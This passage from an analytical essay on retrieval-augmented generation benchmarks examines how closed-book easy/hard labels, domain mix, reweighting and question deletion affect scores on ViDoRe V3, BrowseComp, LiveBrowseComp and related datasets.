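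The two finance collections allow a rough test of how much recency matters. Some of the French reports cover 2023, so they could have been in the training data. If recency were the main obstacle, the French queries should be much easier than the American ones, but the two collections' shares of easy queries are within two points of each other. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the French reports, while four of the other five models did slightly better. Figures from a single report therefore seem hard to recall even when the report is old enough to be in the training data. This is weak evidence, because the collections also differ in companies and language.

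In ViDoRe V3, models can answer far more queries about teaching material than about reports and manuals. French isn't the main obstacle, since the physics slides are in French too. But textbook facts are both general and widely repeated, so the figures can't show which of these makes the queries easier. The closed-book comparison in *From Crawled to Published* has the same limitation, because LOONG's figures from financial reports differ from KILT's Wikipedia facts in both respects. To separate the two causes, someone would have to count how often each answer appears in public text and compare queries within one domain.

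### How the labels change the mix of subjects

Splitting the benchmark into easy and hard queries also sorts it by subject. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures, based on each collection's query count multiplied by its easy share.

| Domains | Share of all 2,419 queries | Share of the 1,175 easy queries | Share of the 1,244 hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and physics | 21% | 38% | 6% |
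| Pharmaceuticals | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Maintenance, human resources and energy | 38% | 28% | 47% |
| Finance, English and French | 26% | 17% | 35% |

Computer science and physics together have only about 70 hard queries. If all the hard queries are pooled into one score, more than a third of it comes from annual reports and almost none from teaching material. A system that is good at reading financial tables will score higher on the hard queries than on the easy ones, regardless of how much its model can answer without documents.

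Given the gold pages, Gemini 3 Pro's domain scores range from 64.1% on the French annual reports to 86.5% on the computer science textbooks. If it scored the same on easy and hard queries within each domain, pooling the domains would still give 74.2% on the easy queries and 70.2% on the hard ones, a four-point gap due entirely to the mix of domains.

The actual gap is 15 points (79.7% to 64.7%), so most of it must come from differences within domains. Even four points probably overstates what the domains contribute, since computer science and physics score well partly because so many of their queries are easy.

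The mix of domains can also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered from the same retrieved page images, and GPT-5.2 was 8.6 points ahead in physics but 7.8 points behind on the American bank reports. Weighting the two models' domain scores by the mix of domains in the easy queries gives GPT-5.2 a lead of 3.4 points, and using the mix in the hard queries gives it a lead of 0.9 points. So the mix alone could produce much of the shrinking lead that Loison and colleagues link to memory. This calculation may overstate the effect of the mix, because GPT-5.2's lead in physics could come from remembering more physics.

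The mix of easy and hard queries may affect the published easy and hard averages, depending on how Loison and colleagues calculated them, which they don't explain. Their overall scores are plain means of the eight domain scores. The easy and hard averages don't seem to be pooled across all queries either. If they were, weighting them by the number of easy and hard queries would give the same result as weighting the domain scores by their query counts, apart from rounding. For Kimi K2, the first method gives 59.0% and the second 59.8%, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

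If the easy and hard averages are also plain means over domains, the subject mix is the same in both, but very small groups of queries get a lot of weight. Computer science has about 29 hard queries. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ queries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for a score of 50% on 29 queries is 9.3 points. A 95% interval would extend about 18 points in each direction, so these queries are too few for a score of their own.

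In a plain mean over the eight domains, the 29 hard computer science queries would determine one eighth of the hard average. A single one of them would move it by $1/(8 \times 29)$, or 0.43 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hard queries. If all hard queries counted equally, it would take five to make up that gap. Giving the domains equal weight also raises the standard error of the hard average from about 1.4 points to 1.9.

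### Physics: better scores without the pages

When most of a domain's queries are easy, documents can add little to the score. The table compares GPT-5's accuracy without documents with Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when given images of the gold pages.

| Domain | GPT-5, no documents | Gemini 3 Pro, gold pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76.3% | 86.5% | +10.2 |
| Physics | 80.5% | 74.5% | −6.0 |
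| Pharmaceuticals | 50.8% | 76.1% | +25.3 |
| Industrial maintenance | 32.2% | 68.2% | +36.0 |
| Human resources | 29.9% | 71.1% | +41.2 |
| Energy | 26.0% | 69.8% | +43.8 |
| Finance (English) | 25.2% | 70.6% | +45.4 |
| Finance (French) | 22.2% | 64.1% | +41.9 |

In physics, a model with no documents scored higher than another model given the correct (gold) pages. The gap is about 18 queries, a little less than twice what chance would typically produce. Even GPT-5-nano, at 74.2%, nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro with the gold pages.

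This doesn't establish that the pages do harm, because the models and prompts also differ, and the judge is related to GPT-5. GPT-5.2 is a closer comparison. It scored 76.5% in physics with retrieved pages, still four points below GPT-5 without any, but its score depended on which pages the retriever found. A better test would be to run Gemini 3 Pro on the physics queries without pages.

The gold pages in physics may also be poor. Annotators rated how relevant each page was to a query, and Loison and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 to measure how well the annotators agreed. AC2 is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It was 0.334 in physics and between 0.714 and 0.809 in every other collection. Several slides in a lecture course may cover the same idea, so annotators could reasonably disagree about which ones answer a question. Some gold sets may therefore lack a useful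 slide or include an irrelevant one, in which case giving them to a model doesn't simulate perfect retrieval very well.

Retrieved text can also lower a model's score, as it did on the BrowseComp questions, and the effect may depend on the subject. *OmniBench-RAG* (2025) tested a Qwen model in nine domains with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved accuracy in several but reduced it by 18.3% in health and 25.6% in mathematics. The paper suggests that the retrieved text did not suit questions that depend on applying rules. The same could be true of some physics queries.

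A high share of easy queries also hides poor retrieval. The best retriever that Loison and colleagues tested, ColEmbed-3B-v2, ranked the gold pages about equally badly in physics and French finance, scoring 47.0 and 44.4 out of 100. But when GPT-5.2 answered from the pages it retrieved, it scored 76.5% in physics and only 49.1% in French finance. Part of this gap is because the French annual reports are harder to read, as the gold-page scores show, and the disputed gold pages may make retrieval in physics look worse than it is. Still, someone who saw only the physics answers would probably think the retriever much better than it is.

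### Comparing subsets with different subjects

Comparing easy and hard queries within each subject keeps differences between subjects out of the comparison. Suppose a benchmark has 100 queries on textbooks, of which 80 are easy, and 100 on bank reports, of which 20 are easy. With documents, a system correctly answers 90% of the textbook queries and 60% of the bank queries, whether they are labelled easy or hard.

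| Method | Easy score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all queries | 84% | 66% |
| Textbooks only | 90% | 90% |
| Bank reports only | 60% | 60% |
| Average the two domains equally | 75% | 75% |
| Reweight the hard queries to the easy mix | 84% | 84% |

Pooling the domains creates an 18-point gap between easy and hard queries, even though the system does equally well on both within each domain. Reporting a score for each combination of domain and label removes this false gap and shows any real gap within a domain. For ViDoRe V3, that would mean 16 scores per system. The scores for hard computer science and physics queries would be very uncertain, and even combining the two would leave a standard error of about six points.

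Averaging the domain scores with fixed weights gives one score for easy queries and one for hard queries. Domains can have different weights. For example, a bank choosing a system for its own reports might give finance 80% of the weight. But each domain has to have the same weight in both averages, and a domain with few easy or few hard queries will make the average for that label less precise.

Reweighting changes the mix of one subset to match the other's. If $a_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in the subset to be changed and $b_d$ its share in the other subset, each query in the domain gets the weight

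$$w_d = \frac{b_d}{a_d}$$

In the example, textbooks make up 20% of the hard queries and 80% of the easy ones, so each hard textbook query gets a weight of 4 and each hard bank query gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted hard score is then $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84$, the same as the easy score.

Reweighting makes scores less precise because a few queries carry most of the weight. Reweighting the hard queries in ViDoRe V3 to match the easy queries' mix of domains would make each hard computer science query count almost seven times. The 1,244 hard queries would then be about as informative as 400 equally weighted ones. Reweighting the easy queries to match the hard mix is better, since every domain has at least 96 easy queries. The 1,175 easy queries would still be about as informative as 700 equally weighted ones.

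### A medical benchmark with matched question sets

In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reweighting to find out what makes a question hard. They translated ten English multiple-choice datasets into Swedish and report results on 9,733 questions, each in both languages. The original collection marks 840 of these questions as hard because fewer than half of the models its makers tested answered them correctly.

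Hard questions have a median length of 61 words, against 27 for the others. This gap may come from how the hard questions were selected, rather than from long questions being harder. The collection includes about 100 hard questions from most of its datasets, although the datasets differ greatly in size. MedMCQA, which consists mostly of short knowledge questions, supplies 27% of all the questions but only about 11% of the hard ones. MedBullets, which has long descriptions of patients, supplies 3% of all the questions and about 10% of the hard ones.

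Molavi and colleagues therefore reweighted the remaining 8,893 questions to match the mix of datasets in the hard subset. This raised their median length from 27 words to 65, slightly above the hard questions' median of 61. The hard questions are long because they come from datasets with long questions.

Reweighting also narrowed the difference in subject matter. Questions on epidemiology and research make up 12.5% of the hard subset, compared with 6.3% of the rest before reweighting and 11.6% after. But it did not narrow the difference in accuracy. Eight open models answered 30.0% of the hard questions correctly in English, compared with 70.3% of the rest before reweighting and 72.3% after. So the mix of datasets explains why hard questions look longer, but not why models fail on them.

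The language comparison has another problem, which reweighting can't solve. Across the same eight models, accuracy was 3.5 points lower in Swedish than in English on the ordinary questions, but only 1.2 points lower on the hard ones. Matching the datasets only reduces the gap on ordinary questions to 3.2 points. Molavi and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that language matters less when the medicine is difficult, since models score close to chance on the hard questions, which the collection's makers chose because models fail on them.

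A hypothetical model guesses among five options whenever it doesn't know the answer, and it knows a fifth fewer answers in Swedish than in English. On ordinary questions, it knows 70% of the answers in English and 56% in Swedish. With guesses included, it scores 76% and 64.8%, a gap of 11.2 points. On hard questions, it knows 10% and 8%, so it scores 28% and 26.4%. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points, though the model still knows a fifth fewer answers in Swedish.

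The study's results for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning show the same compression. The model scored 62.9% in English and 53.7% in Swedish on the ordinary questions, but 17.3% and 18.0% on the hard ones. Both hard-question scores were below the 20.4% expected from guessing, too low to show the model's weakness in Swedish.

The way the questions were selected may further shrink the gap between English and Swedish scores on the hard subset. The collection is in English, so its makers presumably picked questions that models had failed in English, sometimes by bad luck. Including those unlucky failures would lower the English scores more than the Swedish ones.

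This problem affects the hard queries in ViDoRe V3 much less when systems have documents, because there are no options to guess from and the systems score between about 45% and 65%, far from both zero and 100%. Closed-book scores on the hard queries, however, should be close to zero for any model that resembles the panel, so a small gap between two such models' scores is a poor measure of how much their knowledge differs.

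## Should easy queries be deleted or scored separately?

Loison and colleagues kept every query in ViDoRe V3 and published separate averages for the easy and hard ones. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly depending on which pages it received. The retriever ColEmbed-3B-v2 searches page images. The text pipeline searches the pages' extracted text and reorders the results with another model. The hybrid pipeline gives Gemini five page images from ColEmbed-3B-v2 and five page texts from the text pipeline.

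| Pages given to Gemini 3 Pro | Hard queries | Easy queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pages, as images | 64.7% | 79.7% |
| Gold pages, as text | 62.3% | 79.3% |
| ColEmbed-3B-v2, as images | 54.5% | 74.1% |
| ColEmbed-3B-v2, as text | 51.7% | 73.0% |
| Text pipeline | 52.1% | 75.5% |
| Hybrid pipeline | 54.7% | 76.6% |

Replacing the gold page images with retrieved ones lowers scores by 10.2 points on hard queries and 5.6 points on easy ones. Images also beat text by more on hard queries (2.4 to 2.8 points) than on easy ones (about one point or less). Including the easy half of the benchmark therefore makes differences between retrieval systems look smaller, although the two halves also differ in their mix of subjects.

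Easy queries can also hide differences between answering models. Given the same retrieved images, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B all score about 74% on easy queries. On hard ones, Gemini 3 Pro scores 54.5%, Qwen 51.0% and Flash 50.3%.

Loison and colleagues found that hybrid retrieval beat images alone by 2.5 points on easy queries but by only 0.2 points on challenging ones. The smaller lead amounts to two or three queries, and their repeat runs on two collections had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. They conclude that hybrid retrieval performs best on challenging queries, but the evidence for it comes mostly from queries that at least one panel model could answer without any documents.

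An easy label doesn't mean that every model will answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro missed about a fifth of the easy queries even with the gold pages. Better retrieval also helps on these queries. The gold pages cut Gemini's wrong answers from 25.9% to 20.3% on easy queries and from 45.5% to 35.3% on hard ones, a reduction of about 22% in each half. Deleting the easy queries would therefore discard information about the retriever.

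To estimate that cost, let $e$ be the easy share, and let $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_H$ be the gaps between two systems on easy and hard queries. The gap over all queries is

$$\Delta = e\,\Delta_E + (1-e)\,\Delta_H$$

which is about 8.0 points for gold against retrieved images. Deleting the easy queries would raise the gap to 10.2 points, an increase of 28%. But it would also leave 1,244 queries instead of 2,419, which makes the standard error about 39% larger if both kinds of query are equally noisy. The gap would be bigger but slightly harder to distinguish from chance.

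Given ViDoRe V3's share of easy queries, deleting them makes a gap easier to detect only if the gap on easy queries, $\Delta_E$, is less than about 42% of the gap on hard queries, $\Delta_H$. When images are compared with text, $\Delta_E$ is 17% of $\Delta_H$ with the gold pages and 39% with retrieved pages, so deletion would help in the first comparison and make little difference in the second.

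### Replacing the questions

A builder can also replace questions that models can answer from memory with similar ones that they can't. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* introduced a method for this, SeedRG, in May 2026. SeedRG starts from three popular sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Without documents, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% to 50% of the questions from HotpotQA, 39% to 63% from WikiHop, and 75% to 82% from QASC.

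SeedRG generates a replacement as follows:

1. Turn the question and its supporting text into a graph of people, places and other entities and the links between them.
2. Have a language model replace each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, and make the same replacements in the question, the answer and the text.
3. Extract the graph again, and discard the new question if the structure has changed.
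4. Ask a model the new question three times without the text. If any response contains the answer, choose other entities and try again.

One original question was about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, and a model answered it correctly from memory. The replacement question was about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the model replied that the answer was unknown.

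On the replacement questions, accuracy without documents fell to between 1% and 14% on HotpotQA and between 6% and 13% on WikiHop. On QASC it was 14% to 17%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among its eight options. Simply asking a model to write new questions about different entities was much less effective, because the three models could still answer 18% to 53% of them.

The paper then compares four RAG systems and reports that the replacement questions reveal differences between them that the original questions do not. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst systems for two of the question sets.

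| Answering model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, replaced | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The gap grew on HotpotQA but shrank on WikiHop with all three models. One possible reason it shrank is that a poor system can lose points on the original questions by causing its model to get wrong some that it would answer correctly without documents. Few of the replacement questions can be answered without documents, so fewer points can be lost this way. The samples are also small. HotpotQA has 74 questions here, so GPT-5's gap of 2.7 points is two questions and its gap of 17.6 points is 13.

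HippoRAG already scored higher than two other systems, OGRAG and GraphRAG, on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with every model, although the paper says the original sets don't show this advantage. The replacement questions made HippoRAG's lead clearer in some cases but didn't change which system scored highest.

The replacement questions may also be harder to answer from the text. With the correct documents, GPT-5 scored 83.8% on the original HotpotQA questions but 43.2% on the replacements. Suppose it had kept every answer it knew and handled the remaining original questions only as well as the replacements. Its score on the original set would have been

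$$0.500 + 0.500 \times 0.432 = 0.716$$

or 71.6%, which is 12 points too low. The same calculation also falls short for Claude and Gemini. Lost knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, even though SeedRG is designed to keep the difficulty the same. On WikiHop the estimate for GPT-5 is 84%, very close to its actual 83%.

Replacing real facts with invented ones suits questions about named people and places better than questions about real documents. A benchmark builder could rename Citigroup and change its figures throughout an annual report, but the Basel III query would need a fictitious banking standard. Writing questions about recent events, as *LiveBrowseComp* does, avoids invented facts but requires new questions once models have learned the answers.

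### Why some builders delete

The argument for deletion is strongest when a remembered answer defeats the purpose of the test. In *HeurekaBench*, AI agents must analyse biological datasets and draw conclusions from them, but an agent that knows the published finding could answer without looking at the data. *HeurekaBench* therefore drops multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer correctly, and open-ended questions on which both models score above 3 out of 5. The final benchmark has only 50 questions of each kind, and each may require a long analysis, so every question that an agent can answer without the data wastes a good part of the test.

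Deletion can also save human work. In *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use 255 multiple-choice questions to test individual steps of a search, such as planning it and selecting useful evidence. They had several models attempt each generated question and deleted those on which all the models chose the same option. This removed about 70% to 85% of the questions before human experts wrote the reference answers.

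That filter supplies the search results or other material a model needs to answer each question, so it is not a closed-book test. It also checks whether models agree rather than whether they are correct. Along with trivial questions, it therefore removes any question on which every model makes the same mistake, even though such a question could be among the most useful in the set.

*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) filters out easy queries and checks that the remaining ones are answerable. It gives GPT-5.2-chat each query without the video to find those that common sense or general knowledge can answer. It then gives Gemini 2.5 Flash each remaining query with the matching video clip and removes the query if the model fails. This second check should catch many faulty queries that would otherwise be counted as hard. But it also removes sound queries that are too difficult for Gemini 2.5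 Flash, which makes the benchmark less useful for measuring better models.

Deleting easy queries is simpler to justify in training than in a benchmark. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes how the company taught its Beam model to search the web by rewarding correct final answers. Reflection dropped questions that a model could answer without search tools, since a model can earn the reward on those without learning to search. Nobody uses the training questions to estimate how well the system will serve its users, so it matters less if they differ from the questions users ask.

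Deleting easy items also reduces the computation needed to run a benchmark, sometimes with little effect on the rankings. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, using three multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU. They treated a question as easy if seven leading open models all answered it correctly with confidence above 0.8. They also removed questions that seemed contaminated or too similar to others. Together, the filters shortened the benchmarks by 34% to 69%.

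Kendall's tau between the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering was 0.95 to 0.98. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair, so only about 1% to 2.5% of the pairs changed order.

Deleting the easy queries from ViDoRe V3 could change how models rank. If every model answers a question correctly, it adds the same amount to every score, so deleting it can't change their order. But under the any-correct rule, a query is easy if even one of the six panel models answers it correctly without documents, so deleting it can help some models and hurt others. With the same retrieved images, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 2.2 points on the full set of queries, but the two are effectively tied when the easy ones are removed.

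### What deletion loses

People who use a document system don't know which of their questions its model could answer from memory, so they ask both kinds. If $S_E$ and $S_H$ are a system's scores on easy and hard queries, and a fraction $e$ of its users' queries are easy, its expected accuracy is

$$S = e\,S_E + (1-e)\,S_H$$

provided that the users' queries otherwise resemble those in the benchmark.

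With Gemini 3 Pro, the text pipeline scores 1.4 points higher than ColEmbed-3B-v2's images on easy queries but 2.4 points lower on hard ones, so it is the better choice only if more than 63% of users' queries are easy. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but the same calculation works for larger ones. A company can't make this calculation if the benchmark includes only hard queries. A single overall score isn't enough either, because the benchmark's share of easy queries depends on which documents its builders chose.

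Easy queries are also needed to test whether retrieval does harm. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) examines whether misleading documents make GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B abandon correct answers. For this analysis, it uses only questions the model had answered correctly without retrieval.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* describes how such harm can occur when a system searches several times. An irrelevant early result can lead the model to drop a correct first guess and pursue the wrong line of reasoning. A business may more readily accept a system that sometimes fails to find a rare figure than one that makes its model worse at questions the model could already answer.

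Deletion also makes mistakes in the labels harder to correct. A builder who finds that the judge wrongly accepted an answer, or who decides to require two correct answers instead of one, can easily relabel queries that are still in the benchmark. A builder who deletes queries can keep a private copy, but other researchers can't check the decision to delete them.

Benchmark builders who worry that systems earn points for remembered answers can require evidence. *HeurekaBench* does this in addition to deleting questions. Its judge gives full credit for a fact only if the agent ties it to numbers or labels from the dataset, and at most partial credit if the agent seems to rely on general biological knowledge. *FDARxBench* (2026), which asks about official drug labels, has models cite the passages that support their answers when they work from the full label. With such a rule, an easy query can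 still test whether a system finds the right source.

However, requiring evidence also tests whether a model can mark where the evidence is. In ViDoRe V3, Loison and colleagues also asked models to draw boxes around the parts of each page that supported their answers. Gemini 3 Pro marked something on only about 37% of the pages where human annotators had marked evidence. Some of its boxes were on the wrong page but would have been correctly placed on an adjacent one, so a strict rule could reject an answer that the model had read from the document. Asking only for page numbers would be easier, but wouldn't prevent these page errors.

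### Capping the easy share

Capping the share of easy queries keeps some of them while limiting how much they dilute the score. If ViDoRe V3 kept all 1,244 hard queries and capped easy queries at 25% of the total, it would keep about 415 of the 1,175 easy ones. The overall gap between gold and retrieved images would rise from about 8.0 points to 9.1.

The cap is difficult to apply evenly across domains. Computer science has about 29 hard queries, so a 25% cap there would allow only nine easy ones, and a total of 38 queries is too few for a useful score. A cap on the whole benchmark avoids this problem, but the builder then has to decide which domains lose the most queries.

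Gupta and colleagues keep and label a random 10% of the easy questions so that researchers can check whether future models lose the ability to answer them. In ViDoRe V3 that would be about 118 queries, and a score of 78% on that many has a standard error of 3.8 points. The sample could reveal a large drop in a system's accuracy on easy queries, but it couldn't reliably detect a difference as small as GPT-5.2's four-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

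Capping easy queries makes sense when running the benchmark is expensive. Otherwise, it is better to keep every query and publish separate scores for easy and hard ones, because anyone can then apply a cap or delete the easy queries by recalculating the results.

### What a benchmark should report

Separate scores are useful only if readers can tell how the builder made the labels. The table lists the main things to report and how fully ViDoRe V3 reports each one.

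| What to report | In ViDoRe V3 |
|---|---|
| Panel models, with exact versions and test dates | Model names, without dated versions |
| Closed-book prompt and settings | The full prompt |
| Rule for labelling a query easy | At least one correct answer from six models, but the treatment of partly correct answers is unclear |
| Easy share in each domain | Yes, with each panel model's accuracy |
| Scores on easy and hard queries | Averages across domains, but not separate scores within each domain |
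| Closed-book score of each evaluated model | Only for the panel, which includes none of the models that answer with documents |

Exact versions matter because companies update models without changing their names. *RECON* identifies one of its filtering models as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, which includes the version date. The reported settings should include how many attempts each model made and how much it could reason, since both affect the labels. Scores on easy and hard queries should also come with an estimate of how much they vary between runs, because readers may otherwise treat a 0.2-point lead as meaningful when it could be due to chance.

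A model's closed-book score shows how well the labels fit that model only if it was outside the panel. *RECON* reports closed-book scores for its three filtering models on the remaining questions, but warns that these scores are biased downward because the filtering kept questions that those models mostly failed.

Comparing a model's closed-book and retrieval results on each query gives two more useful figures. Let $k$ be its closed-book accuracy, $s$ the share of its known answers that retrieval spoils, and $g$ the share of the other queries that it answers correctly with retrieval. Its accuracy with retrieval is then

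$$A = k(1-s) + (1-k)g$$

Suppose two systems use a model that answers 40% of queries correctly without documents, and both score 65% with retrieval. With retrieval, the first system gets 5% of those easy queries wrong and 45% of the hard ones right. The second gets 20% of the easy queries wrong and 55% of the hard ones right. The second system finds more of what its model lacks, but its builders need to stop irrelevant pages from overriding correct answers. The first mainly needs a better retriever, or a model that reads the pages better.

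*FDARxBench* includes closed-book answering as a regular task, alongside answering with the full drug label, with retrieved passages, and with only the passages that contain the evidence. If a model does much better with the evidence passages than with retrieved ones, most of the remaining problem is in retrieval. The closed-book task also tests whether models rely on drug knowledge that is outdated or doesn't apply to a particular formulation.

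Builders should also publish the panel's answers, because other researchers may need more than the labels. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) puts 830 questions to each model closed-book and sorts the answers into correct, wrong and abstaining. It then keeps the questions the model got wrong and tests whether evidence or hints can correct its answers. Easy/hard labels can't support such a study, because a query is labelled hard whether the models answered wrongly or said "I don't know". For ViDoRe V3, the full record would be about 14,500 short answers, few enough to publish with the queries.

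## How long do the labels stay valid?

The labels in ViDoRe V3 are based on which queries six models from 2025 could answer without documents. Later models can probably answer more of the queries, because they tend to have learned more about the same subjects and their training data is more recent. GPT-5 can't have been trained on Citigroup's annual report for 2024, for example, but a model with training data from 2025 may have been. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark's public queries and answers.

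These causes probably change the labels at different speeds. Questions about figures that appear in a single report may stay hard for several generations of models, since such figures seem hard to recall even for a model trained on the report. Training on a copy of the benchmark could change the labels much faster, because the copy puts each question next to its answer.

A few labels may go out of date in the opposite direction. The query about JPMorganChase's repurchase program doesn't name a year, so a newer model may answer correctly about a later program and get no credit.

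An outdated hard label makes a benchmark look like a stricter test of retrieval than it is. Suppose a system answers half of the hard queries with documents, and its model knows none of the answers. If its owner switches to a newer model that knows 30% of the answers and still gets half of the others right with documents, the score becomes

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65$$

or 65%. The system has gained 15 points with the same retriever. Differences between retrievers also shrink, because a better retriever can only help with the 70% of queries that the model doesn't know. A ten-point gap between two retrievers would become seven points.

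### BrowseComp after a year

OpenAI released BrowseComp's 1,266 questions in April 2025. The question writers started with a fact and added clues until it was the only possible answer. They also checked that existing models failed. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), these models included ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent Deep Research. *LakeQA* (2026) lists GPT-4 and the Deep Research agent as examples. It adds that up to five simple searches could not reveal the answer, and that writers made a question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes.

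This filter was stricter than a closed-book panel because some of the models that failed could search the web. Yet in May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported that MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was correct. A panel that included this model and used the same rule would label at least 44.5% of the questions easy.

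The same study tested six recent models closed-book on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% (Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH).

Pass@4 counts a question as answered if any of four attempts is correct, whereas each model had only one attempt in ViDoRe V3. MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt could therefore be anywhere from 11.1% to 44.5%. The prompt also told models to give their best guess, while the ViDoRe V3 prompt let them say "I don't know". Some of the rise since April 2025 may come from this more lenient test. But BrowseComp answers are short, specific facts that are hard to guess, so leniency is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

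MiniMax's score would be strange if it came from broad knowledge. Five other models, all at least three times as large, scored only 19.7% to 25.5% closed-book on a version of the same questions. MiniMax also had the lowest score of 11 models on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools. It may have trained on BrowseComp or similar material, which would be an example of a public benchmark losing value because it was released. The models also ran under different settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had its reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its score.

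### Searching for what the model already suspects

*LiveBrowseComp* also uses *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) to examine what agents do when they can search. *BrowseComp-Plus* supplies a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that researchers can test the retriever and the model separately. All six agents did worse with the supporting documents removed than they had closed-book.

To find out why, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

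*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often use search to confirm what they already suspect. People who research obscure questions also look up their guesses, so a query based on a guess doesn't prove that the agent knew the answer. But agents that can answer a fifth or more of the questions closed-book will often guess right, which leaves little for them to find by searching. As a benchmark's questions become familiar, it therefore increasingly tests whether agents can confirm answers rather than discover them.

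### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers wrote their 335 questions about events from the previous 90 days, which they took from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped events that had attracted wide attention or whose details might still change.

Annotators turned the remaining events into questions with several clues. In one example, the solver has to name an art film made by two companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Other people then searched for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and dropped the question if they found replacements for all of it. Three more people tried each question, and it stayed in only if none of them solved it within 30 minutes.

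Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its published scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

One possible explanation is that the new questions are harder. To test this, the researchers had a separate group of people try questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, in similar amounts of time, which is good evidence that the questions are about equally hard for people. The new questions could still be harder for agents, for example if the agents' only search service covers new and obscure pages poorly.

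The scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from remembered answers. Six of the models have closed-book results, averaging 26.1% at pass@4. With search, these six averaged 62.0% on BrowseComp and 31.8% on the new questions. If they had answered everything they knew on BrowseComp and done only as well on the rest as on the new questions, they would have scored

$$0.261 + 0.739 \times 0.318 = 0.496$$

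or 49.6%. So remembered answers account for about 18 of the 30 points lost, and probably fewer, because pass@4 overstates what a model knows on a single attempt. Knowing some of the clues without knowing the answer could explain part of the rest. So could web pages that leak BrowseComp answers.

If memory explained the drops, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have lost the most points, but the results don't clearly show this. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score was almost twice that of GLM 5.1, yet it lost 32.4 points while GLM 5.1 lost 34.1.

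The paper also reports that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions. It compares the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. BrowseComp's correlation was 0.87 with BrowseComp-ZH but 0.74 with *LiveBrowseComp*.

With only 11 models, this difference means little. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.97 for the higher correlation and 0.25 to 0.93 for the lower one. Most of the difference also comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions. The table shows correlations recalculated from the published scores, which give 0.77 instead of the 0.74 printed in the paper.

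| Rank correlation of BrowseComp with | All 11 models | Without DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Without DeepSeek v3.2, BrowseComp predicts the models' ranking on the new questions slightly better than their ranking on BrowseComp-ZH. The same three models (Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) lead both BrowseComp and the new benchmark. The evidence that old questions inflate scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misrank models.

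The new questions will age too, because they are public and concern events from early 2026. A model trained on later text may have had both the questions and reports of the events in its training data. The closed-book result of below 2% applies only to the models in the study.

### The scores on Humanity's Last Exam

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues tested each submitted question on several leading models. A short-answer question passed if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts. Human reviewers then selected the final set.

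In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the full set of 2,500 questions, at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attributed such scores to randomness in the models' answers. They thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

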